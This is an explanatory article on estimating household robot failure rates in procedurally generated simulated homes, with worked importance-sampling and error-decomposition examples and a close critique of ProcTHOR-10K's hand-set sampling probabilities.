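# Robot failure rates computed in procedurally generated homes

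## Why a robot's failure rate needs a distribution of homes

A household robot's failure rate is the probability that it fails a stated task in a home. Engineers estimate it by having the robot attempt the task many times in many homes and counting the failures. Testing in real homes is slow and expensive, so much of it now happens in simulated houses made by a program called a house generator. Each run produces a new furnished house, with a layout (the rooms, walls, doors and large furniture) and clutter (the small movable objects on floors and surfaces). Engineers place a simulated robot in each house and run the policy they want to test, which is the program that turns the robot's observations into actions. They then calculate the percentage of failures across a few thousand houses.

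Buyers and regulators want to know how often a given robot fails in homes, and the question has become practical. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported for Reuters on a company betting on humanoid robots to clean cluttered, unpredictable homes. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, start-ups are only beginning to test humanoids for home use, and experts expect wider adoption to take years.

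In September 2026, Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The tasks were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a single safety intervention by a human counted as a failure.

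The 44% failure rate applies to 30 rented homes in one region, with test objects put in place before each trial. A family with two toddlers and a dog might see a much higher rate, and a retired couple with bare floors a lower one. Neither rate would contradict Figure's result. A robot has no single failure rate in homes until someone specifies which homes, and in what proportions.

### The rate as an average

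Write x for one home together with the situation in it: the layout, the clutter, the robot's starting point, the object it has to fetch. Let F(x) equal 1 if the policy fails in x and 0 if it succeeds. A base distribution p, which many papers call the nominal distribution, assigns a probability to every x. The failure rate is the expectation of F under p, meaning the average of F in which each home counts in proportion to its probability:

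μ = E[F(x)] = Σ p(x) F(x)

If the policy behaves randomly, F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and nothing else changes. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define failure probability this way, as the expected value of a failure indicator under a model of what the environment may do. They note that the model comes from expert knowledge or data, and that the resulting probability matters for acceptance and certification.

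Some kinds of testing don't need p. Corso and colleagues use "falsification" to mean the search for any situation in which the system fails, so one counterexample is enough. Stress tests don't need p either. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for household manipulation, compares runs under clean conditions with matched runs under twelve designed perturbation conditions and counts the successes that turn into failures. These counts are useful to someone repairing a policy, but converting them to a failure rate would require knowing how common each of the twelve conditions is in the homes where the robot will work.

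In some fields p is fairly easy to write down. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often a neural network fails to detect the runway an aircraft is approaching. The method was already supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. In that study x consists of two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. Describing a furnished home takes far more numbers, because every chair, cable and sock has a position.

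There is also more than one legitimate p. A regulator might care about all the homes in a country. The manufacturer's warranty department cares about the homes of people who buy the robot, which may be larger than most. A buyer cares about a single home, so their p is a distribution over the states that home passes through in a month. Each p gives a different failure rate for the same robot, and all of these rates are correct.

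Once p is settled, the obvious way to estimate μ is Monte Carlo sampling. Draw N homes x₁, …, x_N from p, run the policy once in each, and take the fraction that failed:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ)

The typical distance between this estimate and μ, its standard error, is √(μ(1 − μ)/N), which shrinks slowly as N grows. Estimating μ to within a relative error ε takes roughly 1/(με²) runs, so rarer failures require more runs. For a robot that fails once in 10,000 homes, a relative error of 10% requires about a million simulated homes, and the robot succeeds in about 999,900 of them.

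Importance sampling reduces the waste. Engineers draw homes from another distribution q, the proposal, which contains more of the dangerous cases, and then correct for having done so. Each result gets a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x):

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with the xᵢ drawn from q

The correction works because q cancels. The expected value of each term is Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x), which equals Σ p(x) F(x), the failure rate under p. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that this requires q to be positive wherever a failure has positive probability under p. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under p. Every weight would then equal μ exactly, so a single draw would be enough to find μ. Nobody can build that proposal without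 already knowing μ, so practical methods approximate it.

The proposal q cancels out of the estimate's expected value, but p remains because it is in the numerator of every weight. A better q reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate Σ p(x) F(x) accurately. If p is the wrong mix of homes, the estimate converges to the wrong failure rate, however well q is chosen.

### Tidy homes and cluttered homes

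A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose there are only two kinds of home. A robot fails in 0.1% of tidy homes and in 5% of cluttered ones. A house generator produces cluttered homes 10% of the time, so the failure rate under the generator is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Now suppose that 40% of the homes where people will use the robot are cluttered. The rate there is

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

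which is about three and a half times as high. The robot is the same, and its behaviour in each kind of home is the same.

Simulating more houses does not narrow the gap. With 10,000 generated houses, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.44% and 0.74%. With a million, it will usually fall between 0.575% and 0.605%. The million-house estimate looks far more trustworthy, and its error bar excludes 2.06% far more firmly.

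Importance sampling doesn't change this either. Suppose the proposal produces tidy and cluttered homes in equal numbers. With the generator as the base distribution, a tidy home gets the weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a cluttered one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5% = 0.59%, as before. But the variance per simulated house falls by a factor of about 2.3, so fewer than half as many houses give the same precision. To get 2.06% from the same runs, one has to replace the weights with 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The 40% share of cluttered homes used in those weights has to come from looking at actual homes.

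The mix of homes can matter as much for comparing robots as for rating a single one, even though every robot faces the same homes. Suppose a second robot fails in 1% of tidy homes and 3% of cluttered ones. In the generator's mix it fails 1.2% of the time, about twice the first robot's 0.59%. In the population with 40% cluttered homes it fails 1.8% of the time and the first robot 2.06%, so a buyer who relied on the generated homes would choose the worse robot for that population. The two robots' failure rates are equal when about 31% of homes are cluttered.

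### Three errors in one number

The wrong mix of homes is one of several reasons why a simulated failure rate can differ from the real one, and it helps to keep them apart. Let g be the generator's distribution and r the distribution of real homes, the base distribution one would use if one had it. When people report a rate under g as though it described real homes, g is acting as a surrogate for r. Write F_sim(x) for what happens to the policy in the simulated version of home x and F_real(x) for what would happen in the physical one. The difference between the reported estimate μ̂ and the true rate then splits into three pieces:

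μ̂ − Σ r F_real = (μ̂ − Σ g F_sim) + (Σ g F_sim − Σ g F_real) + (Σ g F_real − Σ r F_real)

The middle terms cancel in pairs, so this is an identity and requires no assumptions. The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from simulating a finite number of homes. The second is simulation error, which comes from wrong physics, rendering or sensing in a given home. The third is scene-distribution error, which comes from sampling the wrong mix of homes.

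The example can be extended to show their sizes. A laboratory simulates 10,000 houses and counts 62 failures, a rate of 0.62%. If the physical robot fails in 6% of cluttered homes and the simulated one in 5%, the true rate in the population with 40% cluttered homes is 2.46%, and the laboratory's estimate is 1.84 percentage points too low.

| Error | Calculation | Size, in percentage points | Do more simulated houses reduce it? |
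|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.62% − 0.59% | +0.03 | Yes |
| Simulation error | 0.59% − 0.69% | −0.10 | No |
| Scene-distribution error | 0.69% − 2.46% | −1.77 | No |

The confidence interval printed beside a simulated success rate normally covers sampling error alone. In this example that is the smallest of the three.

The proportions are invented, and a bad physics engine could easily make simulation error the largest. The errors have different remedies. Better contact physics or more realistic images reduce simulation error but do not change the share of cluttered homes. A perfect digital copy of one real kitchen has no simulation error, but it cannot be used to estimate how many kitchens are like it.

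Figure's test has no simulation error, since the homes and robots were physical, but it still has sampling error and scene-distribution error. If the 420 trials were independent, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points. They probably were not, since there were 14 trials per home on average and awkward furniture in a home can affect every trial there. In the extreme case where all the trials in a home have the same outcome, the effective sample size is 30 and the standard error is about 9 points. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that rented Bay Area homes differ from the homes of eventual customers.

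### How far apart two rates can be

If the generator's distribution of homes is close enough to the real one, the robot's failure rates under the two distributions must also be close. This guarantee is easy to derive.

A common measure of the distance between two distributions g and r is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If it is 0.01, then for any property of a home at all (a staircase, more than ten toys on the floor, both at once) the share of homes with that property differs by at most one percentage point between g and r. An equivalent formula is

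TV(g, r) = ½ Σ |g(x) − r(x)|

Take the difference of the two failure rates for the same policy, Σ F(x) [r(x) − g(x)]. Some homes are more common under r than under g and contribute positive terms. The others contribute negative terms or zero. Dropping the negative terms can only make the sum larger. In the terms that are left, F(x) is at most 1, so replacing it by 1 can also only make the sum larger. What remains is the total excess of r over g, added up over the homes where r is bigger. Since both distributions sum to 1, that excess equals the total excess of g over r elsewhere, and each is therefore half of Σ |g(x) − r(x)|. That is the total variation distance. Swapping g and r gives the same limit in the other direction, so

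|μ(r) − μ(g)| ≤ TV(g, r)

In the tidy-and-cluttered example the distance is 0.3, because the share of cluttered homes is 10% in one distribution and 40% in the other. The bound therefore allows the failure rates to differ by up to 30 percentage points, but they actually differ by 1.47. Multiplying the distance by the gap between the policy's highest and lowest failure rates across homes gives a tighter bound. Here that gap is 4.9 points, so the tighter bound is 0.3 × 4.9 = 1.47 points, exactly the actual difference. The tighter bound also implies that a policy that does equally well in every kind of home has no scene-distribution error, however bad the generator is.

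The guarantee is nearly useless for rare failures. Suppose a robot fails in 1 in 10,000 generated houses and the total variation distance to real homes is 0.01, which would be a very close match for something as varied as furnished houses. Under the bound, the real failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.01%, and the upper end is about a hundred times the simulated rate. The real rate could reach that upper end in practice if 1% of real homes have some feature, missing from the generated ones, that makes the robot fail every time, while everything else matches.

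The tighter version does not help, because a robot can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time in a few homes. To guarantee that the real rate is at most double the simulated one, the distance would have to be no more than 0.0001. Verifying such a close match by surveying homes seems hopeless, because even a survey of 30,000 homes has only a 95% chance of including one of a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the population.

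The true error may be much smaller than the bound, which covers the worst case. But arguing that a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 carries over to real homes requires evidence about the particular features that make this policy fail, not just an overall score for how realistic the houses are.

### Homes the generator never makes

If g has too few cluttered homes and someone has measured the right share, one can correct the mix by keeping the generated houses and giving each the weight r(x)/g(x), with g as the proposal and r as the base distribution. However much data one has about real homes, this reweighting can't account for kinds of homes that g never generates.

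Weighting is limited by a condition that Delecki and colleagues state, with g now as the proposal. The generator must give a positive probability to every home in which the robot could really fail. Suppose 2% of real homes have a step down into the living room, and the robot falls there half the time. Those homes add one percentage point to the real failure rate. If the generator has no rule that produces a step between two rooms, no simulated home will have one, and there will be no such homes to weight. The weighted estimate then converges to the true rate minus that one percentage point.

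If the weights were exact, their average would settle at 0.98 instead of 1, which would be a warning sign. But exact weights require knowing r(x) for each generated house, and anyone who knew r in that much detail would have little need for the generator. In practice, analysts often rescale the weights to average 1, which removes the warning sign.

A tiny probability is hardly better than zero. If the generator produces the step in only one house in a million, each such house needs a weight of 0.02/0.000001, or 20,000. A run of 10,000 houses will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low. If the run does contain one, and the robot falls, that house adds 20,000/10,000 = 2 to the estimate, giving a failure rate of over 200%. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its average over many runs is correct.

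The only real fix is to change the generator so that it produces the missing homes at a reasonable frequency. But someone first has to notice which homes are missing, and they can't learn that from the simulated results.

### What driving had to work with

Researchers who test self-driving cars met the same problem earlier and were better equipped to solve it. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) set out to estimate the probability of a dangerous event under a base distribution of ordinary traffic. They stated that this probability is meaningful only insofar as one can estimate the base distribution.

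O'Kelly and colleagues used NGSIM, a public dataset of highway traffic from the US Department of Transportation, filmed in part on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They trained neural networks on it to drive as the recorded people did. The method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains one network to produce driving actions and another to distinguish them from the recorded ones. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several such drivers and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the driving networks' last layer. Each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different style of human-like driving, so the result is a probability distribution over driver behaviour based on data.

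O'Kelly and colleagues used their own judgement to set the rest of the base distribution, which covered each car's starting position, angle and speed. Cars started between 80 and 120 metres along the road, at 10 to 20 metres per second, with the middle of each range most likely. Part of p was therefore a reasonable guess, even though they had film of the actual road.

The test put one automated car among five simulated human drivers on about two kilometres of the highway. O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger by the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time in which the car would have hit something if every vehicle had kept its course and speed. To find rare events faster, they used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, shifts the proposal towards the most dangerous of them, and repeats. Under the learned proposal, the other cars boxed the test car in,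 and those behind it drove 20% faster.

Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events per simulated run as plain Monte Carlo. Because the simulator also ran faster than real time, the estimated speed-up over road testing was 10 to 300 times the number of processors. At the strictest threshold, for a car steered by lidar, 1.3 million plain Monte Carlo runs gave a probability of 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs, importance sampling gave 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, and plain Monte Carlo gave 20 ± 14.1, based on only two dangerous events. At a looser threshold, where such events were about a hundred times more common, importance sampling had no advantage. The 100,000 runs also exclude the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to learn the proposal distribution.

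O'Kelly and colleagues sensibly distinguished between using the method to find dangerous situations and using it to estimate their probability. If the base distribution is wrong, the search still finds dangerous situations worth fixing, but their estimated probabilities are unreliable.

Since 2018, the field has gone further in checking the base distribution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from recorded driving, but adds a model of human error because recordings contain too few crashes to learn from. Each simulated driver has some probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjust the probabilities of the various errors until the simulated mix of crash types resembles the mix in real crash statistics. They then use importance sampling with the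 usual weights P(x)/q(x).

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared the simulation with five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. The rates agree partly because the model was tuned to crash statistics, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be without that tuning. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with for traffic density, vehicle speeds or waiting times at lights.

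They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test bypassed the system's perception by giving it the true positions of surrounding vehicles, so the simulation error may be large. Still, the estimate is a rate over a clearly specified kind of traffic, in which human drivers crash about as often as Michigan's records show.

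Once self-driving cars are deployed, outsiders can also compare a simulated crash rate with the rate on real streets, because crash reports and mileage are both public. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes its crash counts from 648 reports, published by the US road-safety regulator, that cover Waymo's cars in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The mileage comes from Waymo's own announcements, which gave 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025.

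Household robotics has no public register of robot failures in homes and no published count of the hours or tasks over which they occurred. More fundamentally, nobody has measured a population of household scenes, so there is no counterpart to the film of Interstate 80 from which to learn what lies on people's floors and how often. A camera above a highway can record thousands of drivers without asking them, but recording clutter requires going into people's homes, preferably when they have not tidied up for the visit.

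Without such a record, researchers use the generator's own distribution instead. ProcTHOR, one of the most widely used generators, samples its houses largely from probabilities that its designers set by hand, much as O'Kelly and colleagues set the starting positions of their cars. But the highway study combined those positions with a model of behaviour learned from recorded drivers. More is set by hand in a generated house, and this can include the amount of clutter.

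## ProcTHOR-10K: houses sampled from hand-set probabilities

ProcTHOR is a house generator that Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) created at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. It extends AI2-THOR, the institute's household simulator, in which a robot can drive around, open a fridge or pick up a mug. ProcTHOR furnishes its houses from a library of 3D models of 1,633 objects in 108 types, from forks to beds, most of which come from AI2-THOR. ProcTHOR-10K is a set of 10,000 houses that the generator produced in about an hour on one workstation. Another 1,000 houses are for validation and 1,000 for testing.

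Each house is sampled at random, and the paper's appendix gives nearly all the probabilities used. Anyone who runs a policy in these houses and reports the unweighted percentage of failures is implicitly using those probabilities as the base distribution.

### From a list of rooms to a floor plan

The generator starts from a room specification, which lists the rooms of a house, their relative sizes and which of them must connect. One specification pairs a bedroom with a bathroom and a kitchen with a living room. The rooms in each pair must connect directly, and so must the two pairs. Deitke and colleagues wrote 16 specifications by hand, covering houses of one to ten rooms, and gave each a sampling weight. They do not list the weights in the appendix, although the weights determine how many studio flats the set contains for every large family house.

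The generator then creates the outline of the house. For most specifications, it samples the length and width of a rectangle separately. With n rooms, each dimension is a whole number between 3√n − 1.5 and 3√n + 1.5, with every value equally likely and a minimum of 2. A four-room home therefore has sides of about 6.

The generator then cuts rectangles out of randomly chosen corners, so some houses become L-shaped or more irregular. For a house with n rooms, the number of cuts is 10 × Beta(n/2, 6), rounded to the nearest whole number. A Beta distribution produces random numbers between 0 and 1, and its two parameters control where they cluster. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), so a four-room house gets 10 × 2/8 = 2.5 cuts on average.

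An existing floor-plan algorithm divides the outline into zones, such as bedroom-and-bathroom and kitchen-and-living-room, and then divides each zone into rooms. The specification's growth weights set the rough proportions. If the bedroom has a weight of 3 and the bathroom 2, the bedroom takes about 60% of their shared zone.

The last step multiplies every length in the plan by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2. A 6 by 6 plan becomes a square with sides of 9.6 to 13.2 metres, or 92 to 174 square metres of floor. The corner cuts remove perhaps a fifth of that, which still leaves a large home for one bedroom. Deitke and colleagues wanted the robot to have more room to navigate, but they capped the factor at 2.2 because larger values often left too much empty space.

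ProcTHOR places the doors next. A kitchen and a living room can share an open gap (37.5% of the time), a door frame without a door (37.5%) or an ordinary doorway (25%). All other connections are ordinary doorways, placed at random along the shared wall. The house also has one door to the outside, which stays shut.

### Furnishing the rooms

Each type of furniture has a room weight from 0 to 3 for each type of room. Zero means the piece never appears there, as with a fridge in a bathroom. One means it is possible but unlikely, two means it appears quite often, and three means it nearly always appears, as with a bed in a bedroom. Other labels record whether the piece can stand in a corner, along a wall or in the middle of the room, and whether a room may contain more than one.

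The generator furnishes each room in rounds. In each round, it divides the free floor into rectangles and chooses the largest one 80% of the time. Otherwise it picks one at random, favouring bigger ones. It then places a piece of furniture that fits there and has suitable labels, and removes the area it covers, plus a margin, from the free floor. It attempts seven rounds in 86.5% of rooms and only one in 0.5%. Deitke and colleagues allowed for fewer rounds because real rooms are sometimes nearly empty.

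The generator has 18 templates, called semantic asset groups, for objects that belong together, such as chairs around a dining table, pillows on a bed, or a sofa facing a television. It fills each slot in a template with a random model of the right type and draws again if the pieces overlap.

The margins around furniture matter for robots. A piece in the middle of a room has 35 centimetres of clear floor on every side. A piece against a wall has 50 centimetres in front of it, so a fridge or drawer can open, but other furniture may stand directly beside it.

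The generator next adds windows, paintings and wall-mounted televisions. Each bedroom, kitchen and living room gets up to two windows, on outside walls only, and any room can have up to four paintings. If a living room has no television yet, the generator tries to hang one 80% of the time. It then uses a formula to place small objects on the tables, counters and shelves.

Finally, a validator checks that a robot can move around the house. It searches outwards from a point inside, over a grid with points 25 centimetres apart, and every room must have at least five points that the robot can reach without moving anything. If the house fails, the generator discards it and makes another from the same room specification. This keeps the intended mix of specifications, but within each specification the accepted houses are easier to move through than they would be under the furniture rules alone.

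### Clutter on surfaces

AI2-THOR's term for a piece of furniture that can hold other objects is a receptacle. For each receptacle, the generator goes through the types of small object that may appear on it. It attempts to place each type with probability

p_spawn + b_house + b_receptacle + b_object

and treats a sum below 0 as 0 and a sum above 1 as 1.

To calculate the first term, Deitke and colleagues counted how often each type of object appeared on each type of receptacle in AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, two older sets of hand-modelled rooms, and divided by the number of receptacles of that type. If 100 desks carried five vases between them, p_spawn for a vase on a desk would be 0.05.

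The other terms are adjustments, or biases. The generator draws b_house once for each house, to make some houses tidier than others:

b_house = −0.3 + 0.4 × Beta(3.5, 1.9)

The mean of that Beta distribution is 3.5/5.4, or about 0.65, so b_house averages −0.3 + 0.26 = −0.04. The receptacle bias is 0.2 by default, 0.4 for shelving units, and zero for chairs and armchairs. The object bias is zero for most types and 0.25 for house plants.

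For an object that appeared on 5% of receptacles in the hand-modelled rooms, the average attempt rate on an ordinary receptacle is therefore

0.05 − 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.21

or four times the counted frequency. For a house plant with the same count it is

0.05 − 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.46

or nine times. These are rates of attempts. The generator tries five random positions on the surface and gives up if the object fits in none of them, so a crowded counter ends up with less than the formula suggests.

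Because the biases are added, not multiplied, they change the frequency of rare objects proportionally far more than that of common ones. An object counted on 1% of receptacles is attempted on about 17%, and one counted on 50% is attempted on about 66%. The second object was 50 times as common as the first in the hand-modelled rooms but is only about four times as common in the generated houses. Chairs have a bias of zero, so an object with a 5% count is attempted on only about 4% of them, although many people leave clothes on chairs.

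Houses also differ a good deal. ProcTHOR never attempts to place the 5% object on an ordinary table in the tidiest possible house, but it attempts to do so on 35% of such tables in the messiest.

This can make a simulated failure rate too high or too low, depending on the task. In object navigation, the robot can succeed by reaching any object of the named category. In an average house with three surfaces that can hold a plant, the chance of at least one plant is 14% at the counted frequency of 5%. At 46%, the chance that the generator attempts to place at least one is 84%, which makes a robot's search for a plant much easier. A robot that has to lift one mug from a counter without knocking anything over faces a harder job than in the hand-modelled rooms.

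The biases don't necessarily make the houses less realistic. The artists who modelled the original rooms may have left out much of the clutter that families create, so adding 0.2 could bring the generated houses closer to real homes. Checking this would require counts of objects on real tables and shelves.

### Where the numbers came from

Deitke and colleagues explain some of their choices and leave others unexplained. The table sorts the main parameters by origin.

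| Basis for the number | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Counts in hand-modelled rooms | How often each small object appears on each type of receptacle |
| The look of the finished houses | Upper limit of the scale factor, receptacle biases, object biases |
| More target objects for the robot to find | Object biases |
| Space for the robot | Enlargement of the floor plan, clearance margins |
| A typical American apartment | Minimum and mean ceiling height |
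| Designers' judgement, with no source given | Room weights, corner cuts, types of connection, rounds of furniture, windows, paintings, spread of the house bias |

None of these numbers was fitted to a sample of real homes. The counts record how often artists put one type of object on another, such as a vase on a desk, in two small collections of scenes designed for robotics research. AI2-iTHOR has 120 scenes, each a single room, and RoboTHOR has 89.

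Deitke and colleagues set the receptacle and object biases by what they call "empirical quality", which in practice means that they generated houses, looked at them and adjusted the numbers. That is a reasonable way to remove absurd houses, because people notice at once when a bathroom has a fridge in it. They are much worse at noticing that plants stand on 46% of surfaces when 20% would be right, since each house looks fine on its own.

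The object biases are also meant to make target objects appear more often. The seven types with a positive bias are house plants, basketballs, spray bottles, baseball bats, pots, pans and bowls. All but the pots and pans are among the 16 categories that Deitke and colleagues trained their robot to find. These houses contain more baseball bats than most real homes do, because the robot can only learn to find a bat in houses that have one.

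Training tasks also differ from everyday requests in how often each object comes up. For 80% of the tasks, Deitke and colleagues chose the target category the robot had practised least, so a basketball came up about as often as a bed. Using the same rule to compute a failure rate would mean assuming that people ask for the two equally often.

### Ceilings, checked against a survey

Ceiling height is the easiest parameter to compare with real housing. The generator draws one height for the whole house, in metres:

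2.5 + 4.5 × Beta(1.25, 5.5)

The Beta distribution has mean 1.25/6.75, or about 0.185, which gives an average ceiling height of 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33 metres, nearly 11 feet. Deitke and colleagues based the minimum and the mean on the typical ceiling height of an American apartment.

According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Structural and geographic characteristics of U.S. homes, by owner or renter status* (2026), which gives preliminary 2024 results from a large household survey, 67.4 million of 132.5 million homes (51%) have no ceiling higher than 8 feet (2.44 metres). Among apartments, the share is 58%. ProcTHOR's lowest possible ceiling is 2.5 metres, so it never generates ceilings as low as those in most American apartments. Ceiling height is the one parameter that Deitke and colleagues tied to real housing, and it is quite inaccurate.

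Ceiling height alone makes the total variation distance between US homes and ProcTHOR houses at least 0.51, because the event "no ceiling above 8 feet" has probability 0.51 among US homes and zero in ProcTHOR. The general bound on the difference between a policy's failure rates in the two sets of homes is therefore no tighter than 51 percentage points.

Ceiling height matters for few household robots. A higher ceiling changes the lighting and the upper part of the camera image, but a robot that looks for mugs on tables will probably do about as well with a high ceiling as with a low one. The overall distance between generated and real houses can therefore be very large because of a feature that has almost no effect on failures.

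### What the sampler leaves out

Stairs are the clearest omission, because every house in ProcTHOR-10K has one floor. Deitke and colleagues planned to add more floors in a second version. Of the 91 million single-family houses covered by EIA's question about storeys, 45% have two or more storeys or a split level. Those houses make up at least 31% of all US homes, since EIA did not ask people in apartments or mobile homes. About 43% of the single-family houses have a basement, which usually means stairs even in a one-storey house. *One-Story Homes Becoming More Popular in New Builds* (2026), from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), reports that 51.4% of new single-family homes had two or more storeys in 2025, down from 52.5% in 2024.

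In a simulated house with no stairs, a robot can't fall down them, lose track of which floor it is on, or search the whole ground floor for an object that is upstairs, so the simulated rate of these failures is zero. Keeping a real robot on one level prevents some of them but not the worst, falling, because the robot still has to recognise the top of the staircase.

The validator also removes homes with a room that the robot can't enter without moving something. In real homes, a laundry basket can block a doorway, and people shut doors. A policy that waits forever in front of a closed bedroom door, or reports that the bedroom does not exist, would fail regularly in a family home but never for that reason in ProcTHOR-10K. The check is much weaker within a room, because the five reachable grid points it requires amount to about a third of a square metre. A room can therefore pass even if most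 of its floor is out of reach. A robot wider than the simulated one used for the check could also get stuck in a house that passed.

For object navigation, Deitke and colleagues similarly filtered the targets, keeping an object only if the robot could see it from a reachable spot within a metre without opening or moving anything. An apple inside a closed fridge is excluded. The filter is sensible for a robot that can't open a fridge, but it also removes the cases in which someone asks for an object that is shut away and the robot searches until its time runs out.

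The clearance margins make tight spaces rarer. Two separate pieces of furniture in the middle of a room are at least 70 centimetres apart, because each has its own 35-centimetre margin. A robot will therefore seldom get wedged between an armchair and a coffee table, run out of space to turn round, or meet a drawer that hits the bed before it is fully open. It may still get caught among dining chairs, because the margin applies to a group as a whole, and the pieces inside it can be close together. The enlarged floor plans also make tight spaces rarer, as does the absence of corridors, since every room is a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen or living room.

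Deitke and colleagues marked small objects such as forks, pens and mugs as unable to stand on the floor on their own. The generator therefore puts clutter on furniture, in amounts that vary widely between houses, and leaves the floor mostly to large objects. Wheeled robots ordinarily have problems such as driving over a pen, dragging a phone cable or mistaking a dark sock for a shadow. These problems hardly arise even in the messiest houses the generator can make, those with the highest possible value of b_house.

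Each of these omissions removes homes or arrangements that are difficult to move around in. No rule makes moving around harder than it is in an ordinary house, except perhaps that larger houses take longer to search. Simulation error aside, a navigation failure rate from ProcTHOR-10K is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The direction of the bias is less clear for tasks on crowded tables.

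### A generator for training

Much of this would be unfair as a criticism of Deitke and colleagues, who say the dataset is meant for training simulated robots in much more diverse surroundings than earlier simulators offered. The Allen Institute for AI's project page, *ProcTHOR*, describes the same purpose.

For a realistic test, Deitke and colleagues paid professional 3D artists to build ArchitecTHOR, a set of ten houses made by hand in about 320 hours. Five are for validation and five for testing. Deitke and colleagues also offer 2,000 generated houses for evaluation.

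The generated houses worked as training material. Deitke and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses, each time until it succeeded in 80% of its training tasks, and then tested it elsewhere. The success rate for object navigation rose from 11.3% with 10 training houses to 27.0% with 10,000 in ArchitecTHOR, and from 8.5% to 44.5% in RoboTHOR. It reached only 9.7% in HM3D, a collection of scanned homes that look quite different from the generated ones.

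Training does not require realistic frequencies. If baseball bats are 20 times too common, the robot gets more practice with bats and loses little. Deitke and colleagues also claim that their 16 specifications allow over 100 billion layouts, and such variety is valuable for training. But a failure rate depends on how probable each layout is, which can't be determined from the number of possible layouts. In importance sampling terms, ProcTHOR was designed to be something like a proposal distribution q. People treat it as the target distribution p when they quote a plain average over its houses. Researchers have since used houses from this generator to evaluate robots too, including in MolmoSpaces-Bench.

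The best argument for still using ProcTHOR in evaluation is that its assumptions are written down. The number that controls how many plants there are is 0.25, and anyone who thinks that is wrong can dispute it, whereas a set of 1,000 scanned homes has no such number to inspect.

Reading the rules closely can also reveal mistakes. After placing one object on a receptacle, the generator tries to add more of the same type, and the printed formula for how many more is

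min(3, Geom(p_spawn) − 1) − 1

Geom(p) normally means the number of tries needed to get one success when each try succeeds with probability p, so rare objects, which have a low p_spawn, need more tries. The formula gives two extra copies about 86% of the time when p_spawn is 0.05, but only 12.5% of the time when it is 0.5. Deitke and colleagues write that they left the biases out of this step to avoid too many copies of one type, so they apparently expected a higher probability to produce more copies, but under this formula it produces fewer. Either the formula contains a misprint, or rare objects in these houses tend to appear in groups of three.

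The sampler is also easy to change. For their work on HM3D, Deitke and colleagues generated another 10,000 houses with four to ten rooms each, to better match the large homes in that collection. A policy trained on these houses succeeded in 13.2% of HM3D tasks, compared with 9.0% for the standard version. The new policy also used a bigger network and had fewer categories to learn, so the houses may explain only part of the improvement. The Allen Institute for AI's *Phone2Proc* goes further by generating a set of ProcTHOR houses based on a user's phone scan of a real home.

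Someone with survey data could do the same. EIA found that 60% of US homes have six or more rooms, not counting bathrooms, which would be a start on better weights for the 16 specifications. Sometimes new houses aren't needed. About 34% of generated houses have a positive b_house. If the generator saved this value with each house, and the correct share of positive values were 60%, one could keep the existing runs and weight each house with a positive value by 0.60/0.34, or 1.76, and every other house by 0.40/0.66, or 0.61. But real homes don't come with a b_house value, so someone would have to count the objects on their surfaces and work out which value fits each home best.

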